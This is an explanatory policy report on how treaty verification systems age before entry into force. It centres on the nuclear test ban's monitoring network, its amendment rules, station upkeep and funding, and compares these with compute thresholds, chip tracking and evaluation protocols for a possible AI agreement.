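# How verification systems go out of date before a treaty enters into force, from the nuclear test ban to AI agreements

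## The wait between signing a treaty and being bound by it

A verification system consists of the instruments, rules and staff that states use to check whether other states keep a treaty. Negotiators usually settle its main features before the treaty binds anyone because, before giving something up, a government wants to know how it would catch a rival that cheats. Years may pass before the treaty takes legal effect. In that time, equipment wears out, better methods appear, and the forbidden activity may stop looking the way the designers expected.

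The longest wait has been for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring network was designed in 1996 and is now nearly complete, but the treaty is still not in force. An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would have the same problem, and AI changes much faster than nuclear explosives do.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

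A government that signs a treaty accepts the text as final and announces that it intends to join. It promises to carry the treaty out later, through ratification, a formal act that in many countries requires a vote of the legislature. Even then the treaty may not yet be binding, because most treaties among many states take effect only once a condition is met, often a minimum number of ratifications. Entry into force is the date from which the treaty legally binds the states that have ratified it. The interim period is the time between the treaty's opening for signature and that date.

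The CTBT opened for signature on 24 September 1996, but it cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it, which is an unusually hard condition to meet. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) explains that these are the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, where the negotiations ended, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency listed as having nuclear power or research reactors. A reactor is a rough sign that a state might be able to make material for a bomb, so the list includes the states whose absence would matter most. Any one of the 44 can also keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

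The test ban treaty cannot enter into force until every state on a specified list ratifies it, and nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023, raising the number missing from eight to nine. Support elsewhere is close to universal. By September 2026 Tonga had become the 179th state to ratify, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* in The Korea Times. This did not bring entry into force any nearer, because Tonga is not on the list.

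The test ban treaty's prospects of entering into force are poor. AP reported in April 2026 that both the United States and Russia had threatened to resume nuclear testing late in 2025. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that prepares the treaty's verification, told reporters that a way must be found for China, Russia and the United States to ratify together. Even if they did, six more states would still have to ratify before the treaty could enter into force.

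### What a preparatory commission does

A preparatory commission is a temporary body of signatory states that builds a treaty's institutions before entry into force. The CTBT's signatories set theirs up on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, and it is still operating thirty years later. All signatories sit in its plenary, which decides policy. A Provisional Technical Secretariat does the daily work, with 340 staff in July 2025 and a budget of about $139 million for that year. From 1997 to 2025 the Commission had roughly $3.15 billion available, according to the CTBTO, and put around four-fifths of it into verification.

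Most of that money has gone into working systems. The main one is the International Monitoring System (IMS), a planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, of which 301 stations had been built by June 2025. The stations already send their measurements to a data centre, which processes them and passes the results to the signatories. The Commission may also train inspectors and buy their equipment, but a state can demand an on-site inspection only after the treaty enters into force.

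The Commission's task is to have the verification system ready when the treaty enters into force. Because nobody knows when that will be, in practice the secretariat has to keep the system ready all the time, and pay for it, even though entry into force may be one year away or thirty. If the secretariat knew the date, it could time its purchases and finalize its designs later.

### Three ways a design ages

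"Out of date" can mean several different things, and the remedies differ.

Wear is the type of ageing in which equipment fails or nobody can repair or supply it any longer. The CTBT's secretariat, for example, must keep replacing station components that reach the end of their operational lives.

Supersession is a form of ageing in which equipment still works but a clearly better method exists. For example, many IMS stations still use older detectors for radioactive noble gases, which can leak from an underground explosion, although a new generation of detectors is more sensitive and reliable.

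Target change is a form of ageing in which the activity that instruments must detect changes, or the background they must distinguish it from does. If a new factory near a station released the same radioactive gases as a bomb test, the detector would still work as well as when it was new, but an alarm would be weaker evidence of a test.

The kinds can overlap. A manufacturer may stop making a spare part because a better product has replaced it, and supersession then leads to wear. They are still worth separating because some do more damage than others. A worn-out station stops sending data, and everyone notices. A superseded station still does what the states agreed it should do, and only falls short of what a newer one could achieve. After target change, the instruments may pass every calibration even though their readings no longer show whether states are complying with the treaty, and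 this can go unnoticed for some time.

Whether anyone can repair the damage depends on legal rigidity, which is how hard it is to change a design by the procedures a treaty allows. Rigidity alone does not make a text outdated, since even one that nobody can amend may stay accurate for decades if circumstances do not change. When they do change, the difficulty of updating a detail depends largely on where the negotiators put it. If a number or method is in the treaty's text, governments have to agree to change it, and each may use the occasion to reopen something else. If the text states only a purpose and leaves the method to a manual, a technical committee may be able to update the method. The CTBT's list of 44 states is an example of a rigid provision. It still rests on reactor data from December 1995 and April 1996, so it omits states that have built their first reactor since then.

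### Three tools for checking an AI agreement

An AI agreement would need something to do the work that seismometers and gas detectors do for the test ban. Three candidates matter here.

The first is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report the training run or a ban on it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. A developer can estimate it before the model exists, when there are no abilities to test yet, but it is only a proxy for those abilities. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold stay harmless. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability, undermines both conditions. This is target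 change, in the terms used above, and it means that inspectors could count the operations perfectly and still miss a dangerous model.

Chip tracking means recording where AI chips are, who holds them and, in some proposals, what the holders run on them. It is conceivable because a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett notes. But smuggled chips leave no record of where they are or who holds them, and governments may refuse to let anyone count the chips in military data centres.

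An evaluation protocol is a fixed procedure for testing an AI model. It consists of the tasks, the test software, the scoring and the result that triggers action. Of the three tools, it comes closest to measuring what governments worry about, because it tests what a model can do. Its typical problem is saturation, which occurs when the best models score too high on a test for it to distinguish between them.

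### Where AI diplomacy stands in December 2026

There appears to be no binding AI agreement with a verification system, and no interim body like the CTBT's Preparatory Commission to prepare verification for an AI agreement that is not yet binding. The closest equivalent is a dialogue between the United States and China, but it is only loosely comparable.

China and the United States held the first round of their AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times's *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. Washington calls the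 talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". Both texts describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another meeting due by or in November. Neither quoted passage mentions limits on AI or ways to check them.

In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These exchanges might one day contribute to a shared evaluation protocol. For now, each side would be telling the other how it tests, without agreeing on a common test or on the consequences of failing it.

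President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the most specific commitment so far, but it looks weak on the available evidence. No written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is also very hard to check from outside who makes a decision inside a military command.

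The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the November exchange for the 27th. Whether it took place is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

This is not the early stage of a treaty. VOA notes that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. A tracking scheme would have the two states share control over chips, but at present the United States imposes controls on China.

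AI diplomacy has not yet produced a text to sign, as the test ban negotiations did, so no interim period has begun. A threshold or test can still go out of date, because it starts to age when its designers settle on it, which may be well before signature. The time that matters runs from that point to entry into force, and it can be longer than the interim period.

### The draft agreement of Scher and colleagues

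There is no official text to examine, so the most detailed one available is a draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, outlines a regime based on it. He wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development and urges them to act soon, so he has reason to stress how quickly that option could be lost. His outline of the regime's parts is useful even if he overstates the urgency.

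The central measure is a ban on training runs above a stated compute threshold. To make the ban enforceable, states gather all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. Monitoring mechanisms on the hardware check that nobody uses the chips for prohibited training and guard against tampering. States also monitor chip production closely so that new chips go only to monitored sites. Each state applies the measures at home, and other states verify that it does. If states came to distrust the monitoring mechanisms, the last resort would be to switch chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would also stop all the useful work the chips were doing.

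Inference, which means running a trained model, stays legal under this regime for existing systems, on the assumption that they are not catastrophically dangerous. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. If that assumption were wrong because someone had trained a catastrophically dangerous model before the agreement took effect, inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones, and he doubts that this could be done at an acceptable cost.

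The CTBT bans every nuclear explosion, however small, so its rule contains no number that could become wrong and can hardly go out of date, even though its instruments can. The rule in the draft AI agreement, by contrast, depends on a figure that algorithmic progress can overtake.

The draft would address this by restricting research that undermines the regime, including research that raises general AI capabilities and research on distributed training, which spreads one training run over many smaller clusters. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restriction to hold AI back for more than a few months. But the restriction would bind nobody until the treaty entered into force. In the meantime, researchers could keep improving their methods, and Barnett raises the possibility that states expecting a ban would stockpile chips.

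Most of the behaviour that the CTBT forbids has stopped even though the treaty has not entered into force. By Floyd's count in the AP report, states carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen in the thirty years since. China and Russia say that they observe a moratorium, although no treaty obliges them to. Research on training AI models with less compute is under no comparable moratorium, so a compute threshold would become more outdated the longer an agreement went unratified.

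## What the test ban's designers fixed in 1996 and who may change it

The test ban's verification system depends on many details, such as the number and location of its stations and how large an area inspectors may search. Some are in the treaty, where nobody can change them until it enters into force. Others are in manuals, which the Preparatory Commission can revise in the meantime.

### Four networks, a data centre and inspections

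More than half of the 321 stations are seismic, because a state that wanted to test in secret would most likely do it underground. Fifty primary stations send data continuously. The 120 auxiliary stations send data only on request from the data centre, usually to refine the time and place of an event that the primary stations have detected. Telling explosions from earthquakes is the hard part. The National Academy of Sciences' *CTBT Monitoring Capability* (2002) describes one method, which compares waves that pass through the Earth's interior with waves that run along its surface. If a shallow earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong interior waves, the earthquake's surface waves are typically six to eight times larger.

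Eleven hydroacoustic stations cover the oceans. Six use underwater microphones, mostly hung about a kilometre down, where a layer of water traps sound and carries it so far that one station can monitor a whole ocean basin. The other five are less sensitive and use seismometers on the coast. Sixty infrasound stations record pressure waves in the air whose frequency is too low for people to hear.

The 80 radionuclide stations are meant to show whether an explosion was nuclear, which the other instruments cannot do. They pump air through filters to detect the radioactive products of a nuclear explosion, and sixteen laboratories recheck samples. All the stations collect particles, but particles rarely escape from an underground test, so Auer and Prior (2014), in *A new era of nuclear test verification*, stress the importance of xenon, a noble gas that leaks out more easily. The treaty requires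 xenon detectors at only 40 of the 80 stations when it enters into force.

The International Data Centre in Vienna combines the measurements and sends states a list of events. It screens out events that look natural, for example because they happened too deep in the Earth, but the states judge whether anyone has broken the treaty.

Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects a test can request an on-site inspection. The Executive Council of 51 member states must decide within 96 hours, and approval requires at least 30 votes. At most 40 inspectors may then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, which the Council can extend by up to 70 more.

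### How the experts chose the network

A treaty signed in 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground but had no international monitoring, so governments relied on their own intelligence. By the mid-1990s, according to the National Academy of Sciences, most countries were no longer satisfied with this, because it meant depending mainly on the United States. They wanted a network whose data every member could see. The stations are spread so widely because an international network has to cover the whole world more or less equally and can't concentrate on distrusted countries as an intelligence agency can.

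Negotiations began in Geneva in January 1994, according to the Acronym Institute (1996), a British disarmament research group. One working group dealt with verification and another with legal and institutional questions. In early 1995, technical experts under the verification working group spent four weeks on the monitoring network and produced a 97-page report, the Conference on Disarmament's *International Monitoring System Expert Group* (1995).

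The seismologists had a head start. Planning and building the seismic networks took more than 20 years in all, and a trial network about the size of the future primary one had been running since 1 January 1995. The final choices were still hurried. Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer (1995) report that the negotiators wanted a seismologists' meeting ending on 1 December 1995 to produce enough technical material for the expert group to agree on a list of auxiliary stations within the next two weeks. That material would be based on less than a year of trial operation.

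### The one-kiloton goal

According to the National Academy of Sciences, the network's designers wanted it to detect explosions as small as about one kiloton, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, but they never made this a formal requirement.

The Academy's version is more accurate than the one the US National Science Foundation gave in a press release two days after the treaty opened for signature (NSF 1996). The foundation announced that the treaty called for a seismic network able to detect events of magnitude 4.25, or roughly one kiloton, and to locate them to within 1,000 square kilometres. The Protocol, a technical supplement to the treaty, gives the number of seismic stations but no magnitude or yield that they must detect. It does include the figure of 1,000 square kilometres, but as the largest area that inspectors may search. Seismologists made it their goal for locating events,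 since a less precise estimate might send the inspectors to the wrong place.

"One kiloton" is also less exact than it sounds. For explosions packed tightly in hard rock, the Academy uses a relationship based on Soviet tests in Kazakhstan:

$$\text{magnitude} = 4.45 + 0.75 \log_{10} Y$$

where $Y$ is the yield in kilotons. One kiloton then gives magnitude 4.45, and magnitude 4.25 corresponds to only about 0.54 kilotons. In soft rock, the explosion behind the same magnitude could be ten or more times larger. The goal also assumes that nobody tries to muffle the explosion.

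The network exceeded its goal without any amendment. Its planners had worked mostly with waves that travel thousands of kilometres through the deep Earth, but they spaced the stations closely enough to also use regional waves, which are stronger near the source. By 2002 the Academy judged that this allowed monitoring well below one kiloton, and *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) gives the worldwide monitoring threshold as about 100 tons.

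### Where each detail sits

The CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) contains the treaty, its Protocol and annexes, and the resolution that set up the Preparatory Commission. The manuals are separate documents. The table shows who could change each part of the design once the treaty is in force.

| Layer | What it contains | How it can change after entry into force |
|---|---|---|
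| Treaty articles | The four sensing technologies, the rules on who pays for stations, the vote on inspections | Ordinary amendment |
| Protocol, Part I | The number of stations in each network, the data centre's tasks | Simplified procedure, for technical or administrative matters |
| Protocol, Part II | The inspection rules, including permitted techniques | Ordinary amendment |
| Annexes to the Protocol | The name, place and type of every station, and the measurements used to screen events | Simplified procedure, for technical or administrative matters |
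| Operational manuals | Technical requirements for stations and detailed working procedures | Decision of the secretariat, with the Executive Council's approval |

The Protocol and its annexes are an integral part of the treaty, so the location of a seismometer has the same legal status as the ban on nuclear explosions. The manuals are explicitly not part of the treaty. Part I of the Protocol gives the number of stations in each network and requires them to meet whatever technical requirements the network's manual contains. The Protocol does not include, for example, the rates at which Auer and Prior report that radionuclide stations pump air, which are at least 500 cubic metres an hour when sampling particles and 0.4 when sampling noble gases.

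### How Article VII works

Article VII sets out two ways of changing the treaty. Ordinary amendment can change any part of it but is very hard to complete. Any party (a state bound by the treaty) may send a proposal to the Director-General, who circulates it. If a majority of the parties reply within 30 days that they want to consider it further, all parties are invited to an Amendment Conference. To pass, the proposal needs votes from a majority of all parties, including those absent, and no votes against. The amendment takes effect for every party once all the states that voted for it have ratified it.

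An article-by-article analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that this gives each state two ways to veto an amendment. It can vote no, or it can vote yes and then fail to ratify. With 180 parties, an amendment would need at least 91 votes in favour and then ratification by every state that voted for it, and any of those ratifications could stall in a national legislature. FAS says the purpose is to keep every party under the same rules while giving legislatures a chance to block a change. A state that supports an amendment but doubts that its own legislature would ratify it would therefore help more by abstaining, provided the amendment has a majority without its vote.

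Under the simplified procedure, a party sends its proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to assess the consequences. The Executive Council decides whether the matter is technical or administrative and makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved without a vote or ratification. If a party does object, the question goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, which can approve the change by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

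An approved change normally takes effect 180 days later. But the Council should as a rule recommend that changes to stations take effect as soon as the Director-General announces the approval, so an uncontested move could be complete in about six months. The host state must agree to the change, which gives it a veto the other parties lack.

The simplified procedure covers Parts I and III of the Protocol (Part III deals with confidence-building measures, such as voluntary notice of large chemical explosions) and the Protocol's two annexes. It does not cover the inspection rules in Part II, even for purely technical changes. Article IV also requires an ordinary amendment to add or remove a sensing technology. States presumably wanted to prevent a majority from later voting to let inspectors do more on their territory than they had agreed to in 1996.

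### What has to wait for entry into force

A state can propose an amendment or a technical change only after the treaty enters into force, and the bodies that would handle the proposal do not exist yet. The Conference of the States Parties first meets within 30 days after entry into force, and it then elects the Executive Council and appoints the Director-General.

This follows partly from a decision about who should run the treaty. Sweden, Egypt and Brazil wanted the existing International Atomic Energy Agency to do it, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). The United States and China strongly opposed this, and the negotiators settled on a new organization that would start work when the treaty took effect. Using the Agency would not have solved the problem by itself, though, because a treaty that is not in force gives no organization the power to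 amend it.

The treaty's arrangements for keeping up with science also can't begin until it enters into force. The Conference is then supposed to review scientific and technological developments, and may set up a scientific advisory board. A larger review follows ten years after entry into force, which would have been 2008 if the treaty had taken effect in September 1998, the earliest date it allowed. The negotiators foresaw some delay. If the treaty was not in force after three years, the states that had ratified it could meet to discuss how to speed up ratification, but the meeting had no power to update the design.

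In the meantime, the Preparatory Commission works under a mandate that comes from a resolution of the signatories and does not depend on entry into force. It builds and runs the monitoring system. It also drafts the operational manuals, including the technical specifications for every type of station, and the list of inspection equipment. If its members cannot agree, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.

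The Commission began this work early and in detail. According to the CTBTO's record, participants presented 51 papers at one of the first sessions of Working Group B, the Commission's technical committee, and ten task leaders brought draft reports that experts had been able to work on from home.

The Commission cannot change the treaty, the Protocol or the annexed list of stations. If experience shows that the list needs changes, the Commission can recommend them to the first session of the Conference. The manuals are only drafts until that session adopts them, so the Conference could in principle reopen thirty years of technical decisions. It would have little reason to, since the stations already follow the drafts, and two-thirds of the members could approve them even if the rest objected.

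### Three changes, from easy to hard

Suppose the secretariat wants to replace an old xenon detector with a more sensitive model. The Protocol requires only that the station be able to detect the relevant noble gases. If the new detector meets the requirements in the draft manual and funding is available, the secretariat can arrange the installation with the host state, which owns the station. If the draft describes the old type too specifically to allow the new one, the Commission can revise it, and neither step requires any government to ratify a change.

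Moving a station is harder. A seismic station may need to move because a town has grown up around it and traffic now drowns out weak signals. The station's location is listed in the Protocol's annex, so a formal move has to wait until the treaty enters into force, and then requires the host's agreement and the simplified procedure. Until then, the Commission can only recommend the change to the first Conference, and it is unclear from the Commission's mandate whether that session could adopt it directly. The same would apply if a planned station could not be built at its listed site.

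Moving a station to another country could also weaken the original host's case for a seat on the Executive Council, because the number of monitoring stations a country hosts is one of the criteria regions may use to choose members. If a station breaks down, the treaty allows temporary cover for a year at a time, but this too needs the Council's approval.

Adding a new sensing technology is harder still. Article IV names two candidates, satellites and sensors for the electromagnetic pulse that a nuclear explosion gives off. In the Academy's comparison, none of the four IMS technologies can help to detect a test in near space, while electromagnetic sensors can make a major contribution. But adding them to the IMS would require an ordinary amendment, with both of its vetoes, and nobody can propose one yet.

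Some new technologies would not justify amending the treaty. *Antineutrino Detectors Remain Impractical for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2020), a study from Sandia National Laboratory in the United States, finds that detectors for antineutrinos, particles that nuclear explosions emit in enormous numbers, could not help to verify the ban. Antineutrinos hardly interact with anything, so the detector used to discover them would have caught only a few of the roughly 10²⁴ from a one-kiloton explosion, even from a few hundred metres away. The difficulty of amending the treaty has therefore not weakened verification in this case.

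States can also use a new technology without adding it to the IMS. The treaty allows a government to base an inspection request on information from its own satellites and other national systems, so a better sensor could help expose a test without an amendment. But countries without such systems would then have to rely on those that have them, and avoiding that reliance was much of the reason for building an international network.

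### How frozen is the design?

Part of the design can still be changed, and it is the part where technology moves fastest. The secretariat can replace instruments, and the Commission can rewrite the specifications they have to meet. The Protocol also provides for the data centre to improve its methods with experience, and leaves the procedures to a manual.

The station list is largely frozen, but this seems to have done little harm to detection so far. Sites that were good for detecting explosions in 1996 are usually still good, and the spacing of the stations has allowed better performance than the planners aimed for. The harm to xenon monitoring is clearer. The negotiators planned to extend it beyond the first 40 stations but left the decision to the first regular annual session of the Conference, so the expansion now depends on the treaty's entry into force.

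The inspection provisions are the part of the text most likely to become outdated. Inspectors may use only the techniques listed in Part II of the Protocol, but several entries are broad enough to allow better equipment. For example, the entry on sampling solids, liquids and gases covers tests for argon-37, a radioactive gas. According to Auer and Prior, the permanent stations could not measure this gas with enough sensitivity in 2014.

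Other rules are much narrower. On the first flight over the inspection area, the team may use field glasses, passive location-finding equipment, video cameras and hand-held still cameras. Infrared imaging and radiation measurements are allowed only on an additional flight, which needs the inspected state's consent. The rules are also written for aircraft with inspectors on board, so it is unclear whether a drone would be acceptable.

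None of this matters in practice yet. But unless the parties had already managed to amend Part II, the first real inspection would follow the 1996 rules, however good the Commission's equipment had become.

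## Ageing monitoring stations and the cost of replacing them

The secretariat can replace worn-out equipment without amending the treaty, so funding limits replacement more than law does. Much of the network is already old. *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System* (Pérez Campos, 2025) reports that 180 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories were in place when North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and 252 by its second test in May 2009. Any equipment from 2006 that has not been replaced is now at least twenty years old.

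### How a station wears out

A station's parts age at different rates. A seismic station, for example, needs a seismometer, a digitizer that turns its signal into numbers, computers that authenticate and send the data, and a power supply. The computers may need replacing several times before the borehole that holds the seismometer does. The secretariat therefore plans for each part separately. It uses the term recapitalization for replacing or largely renovating a station or its parts when they reach the end of their service life or become functionally obsolete.

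In *The development of a long term strategy for the sustainment of the International Monitoring System*, Pérez Campos and Grobbelaar (2025) warn that spares for ageing equipment are becoming scarce and that specialized suppliers may disappear. A few hundred stations are a small market, so manufacturers have little reason to keep making old models for them. Once a model is out of production, one faulty part can force the secretariat to replace several working parts as well, because they may not be compatible with the new model.

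Stations of the same age are also likely to fail at around the same time. The 72 facilities added between October 2006 and May 2009 will all pass the twenty-year mark in a period of under three years, starting now. If many of them broke down together, the secretariat would need money, spares and engineers for all of them at once. Detection could also suffer, because a network can usually compensate for losing one station, but perhaps not several in the same region.

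Underwater stations are especially hard to repair. The hydroacoustic station at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, has a damaged main cable on its northern side. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the secretariat tested the cable from the shore in 2025, ordered a new section and checked whether a candidate ship was suitable. It scheduled the repair for 2026.

### The twenty-year plan

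In 2023 the secretariat began developing a long-term strategy for keeping the network working. The resulting plan covers twenty years from 2026, and the secretariat expects to update it every six years. The plan depends heavily on estimates of how long each part of the network will last.

According to Pérez Campos and Grobbelaar, the secretariat started these estimates with manufacturers' figures where it could get them, and compared them with its own records of equipment failures over the past twenty years. It also consulted station operators and the managers of other seismic networks. It considered when each type of equipment was likely to become obsolete, whether anyone could repair it, and when maintaining it would cost more than replacing it. It then used the lifespans to calculate an average cost for each type of subsystem, which it could spread over the twenty years.

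The secretariat also has to decide which stations to renovate first. *Modelling IMS seismic and infrasound networks sustainment needs*, by Doury, Ketata and Kramer, describes a method for scoring the risk at each station. It estimates how likely each part is to fail from its age as a share of its expected life. A pressure sensor at an infrasound station, for example, has used up 80% of its expected life if it is 12 years old and should last 15. The method also estimates how much a failure would matter. A failure matters more if the manufacturer no longer makes or supports the model, and less if the station has many sensor sites and can work without one. The method then combines the scores for all the parts with how well the station has been delivering data to produce a score for the station. The stations with the highest risk are scheduled first.

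This method does not yet account for a station's remoteness, its environment or any supply problems, all of which Doury and colleagues would like to add. An Antarctic station could therefore get the same score as one beside a main road, even though a breakdown in Antarctica would take much longer to fix. The scores are only recommendations, so staff can correct for this when they make the final decisions.

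### What the secretariat fears from delay

Pérez Campos and Grobbelaar list 15 risks, many of which make one another worse. As equipment ages, it fails more often and stations spend longer out of action. Obsolete equipment also costs more to maintain, which leaves less money to replace it. The secretariat loses engineers who understand the old designs. They also list damage from climate change and new cybersecurity threats, such as quantum computers that could undermine the methods for proving that data are genuine.

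With fewer working stations, the data centre would miss more events and locate the others less precisely. The risk is greatest for small explosions. North Korea's first test had a magnitude of about 4.1, and Pérez Campos reports that 22 stations detected it. Their data narrowed its location to an area of 880 square kilometres, just under the 1,000 that inspectors would be allowed to search. For the second test the area was 265 square kilometres, partly because the network had more stations and partly because the explosion was larger.

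Pérez Campos and Grobbelaar say that one way to limit the damage would be to rely more on states' own monitoring systems and on voluntary help. This might keep detection going, but it would again depend on a few well-equipped countries, a dependence the international network was supposed to end.

The risks are plausible, but it is hard to say how soon they would occur. Pérez Campos and Grobbelaar do not estimate how likely they are, and they work for the organization that would receive the extra money. They advise most firmly against running equipment until it fails, because the station might then send no data for a long time.

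### How much of the network needs replacing

Pérez Campos says the network carries "technical debt", a backlog of replacements that the secretariat has put off. She uses revalidations as a rough measure of how many replacements it has made. A revalidation is a new check of a station's certificate after a major change, such as new equipment that affects how well it detects events. Her chart, which runs to 2024, shows that only 60 of the 273 certified stations had been revalidated. This suggests that almost four-fifths had not yet had a major replacement, although some were too new to need one.

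A chart by Pérez Campos and Grobbelaar divides the stations among four stages of life: installation and certification, operation and maintenance, major improvement, and recapitalization. The shares are 4%, 51%, 9% and 36%. If they are in the same order as the stages, more than a third of the stations have reached recapitalization.

The CTBTO's station counts only partly confirm this order. At the end of 2025, 15 stations were under contract negotiation, under construction or awaiting certification, about 5% of the 308 stations on which work had started. This roughly fits the 4% for installation and certification. But if the chart also includes the 13 stations on which work had not started, the share rises to 9%, which would match a different figure. The 36% is therefore likely but uncertain.

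The secretariat worked on 62 recapitalization projects in 2025 and completed 13. Just over half of the 62 were at radionuclide stations, including 14 replacements of noble gas systems, some with next-generation detectors. The network had 319 certified stations and noble gas systems at the end of the year, so at 13 a year it would take more than 24 years to renew each of them once. That year may not have been typical, and some projects replace much more than others. Still, the secretariat would probably have to work faster to renew the whole network within its twenty-year plan.

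### Data availability

The network still delivers most of its data. Data availability is the share of expected data that the data centre receives. The CTBTO calculates it only for certified stations, so the table also gives the number of stations the treaty provides for.

| Network | Planned | Certified at the end of 2025 | Data availability in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 87.82% |
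| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84.14% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 84.52% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 97.54% |
| Radionuclide stations (particles) | 80 | 73 | 95.53% |
| Noble gas systems | 40 | 26 | 87.32% |

For the primary seismic network, 87.82% availability is equivalent to every certified station sending no data for about 44 days a year. The noble gas figure is similar, but it excludes the 14 of 40 systems that are not certified. If those count as delivering nothing, availability falls to about 57% of the level planned under the treaty.

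The auxiliary seismic stations have the lowest availability, partly because the treaty makes the host country responsible for running and maintaining them, while the Commission pays only for authenticating and transmitting the data. The CTBTO says this is a significant challenge for developing countries whose station is not part of a larger network with its own maintenance programme. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan contribute money to help, and two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operations in 2025.

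These averages cover only one year, so they do not show whether wear is getting worse. In August the EU (2026) acknowledged that availability had stayed high in the first half of 2026, so there is no sign yet of the sharp decline that the secretariat fears. But keeping it high takes effort, and in 2025 the secretariat made 18 urgent purchases for stations that no longer worked as required or were at risk of no longer doing so. Replacing equipment can also interrupt the data, because engineers may have to take a station offline to renovate it.

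### What the Commission spends and what it needs

About 18% of the roughly $3.15 billion available to the Commission from 1997 to 2025 was for a fund that pays for installing and upgrading stations. That share was $557.57 million, an average of $19 million a year. In 2025 the Commission spent $23.5 million from the fund, slightly more than its annual average while it was building most of the network, but that amount buys much less than it did in 2005.

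The Commission budgets partly in dollars and partly in euros, and its 2025 budget of $139.31 million is the sum of the two with one euro counted as one dollar. At the exchange rate used for the $3.15 billion total, the budget would be about $149 million.

In November 2024 Floyd warned the signatories that continuing at the current level of funding "won't work" and "poses high risks to the network" (CTBTO, 2024). A year later they adopted a budget with zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027, which means that the total in dollars and euros stays the same regardless of inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, $139.31 million in 2027 would buy only what about $131 million bought in 2025. Before the decision, the EU (2025) agreed with Floyd that such a budget would have consequences for the upkeep of the stations.

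The signatories softened the decision by giving up $9.9 million of a budget surplus that would otherwise have gone back to them, so that the secretariat could spend it on the stations. They also agreed to use any savings for station upkeep and training, according to *Philippines Calls on States to Uphold Moratorium on Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2025). But a surplus can pay for only a few years of the twenty-year replacement plan. By May the EU (2026) had expressed concern about the growing technical debt.

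There appears to be no public estimate of how much more money the network needs. Pérez Campos and Grobbelaar describe a "critical funding gap" but give no figure. The secretariat has given signatories detailed costings and seven information papers on its strategy, so governments presumably know its estimate.

A crude calculation suggests a gap is plausible. If everything bought with the $557.57 million had to be replaced every twenty years at the original prices, the cost would be about $28 million a year, compared with the $23.5 million spent in 2025. Inflation would make the actual cost higher. It could also be lower, because the total already includes some upgrades and some items, such as boreholes, may last longer than twenty years. The calculation cannot replace the secretariat's estimate, and it gives little indication of whether the gap is critical.

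### Unpaid contributions

The Commission also does not receive all the money in its budget. By the end of 2025 it had collected about 84% of that year's contributions, down from about 94% or 95% a year earlier. The shortfall was probably more than $20 million, about twice the surplus that states had set aside for the stations.

The United States is a large part of the problem. It was one of 20 states that had paid only part of their 2025 dues by 31 December 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). The edition for 23 August 2026 lists 95 states that had paid their 2026 dues in full and 27, including China and Russia, that had paid in part. The United States is on neither list, so it had apparently paid nothing towards 2026 by then.

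In June the EU (2026) asked the secretariat to keep sharing its contingency plans. The signatories had not yet agreed on an updated budget for 2027, though they had already decided it should not grow.

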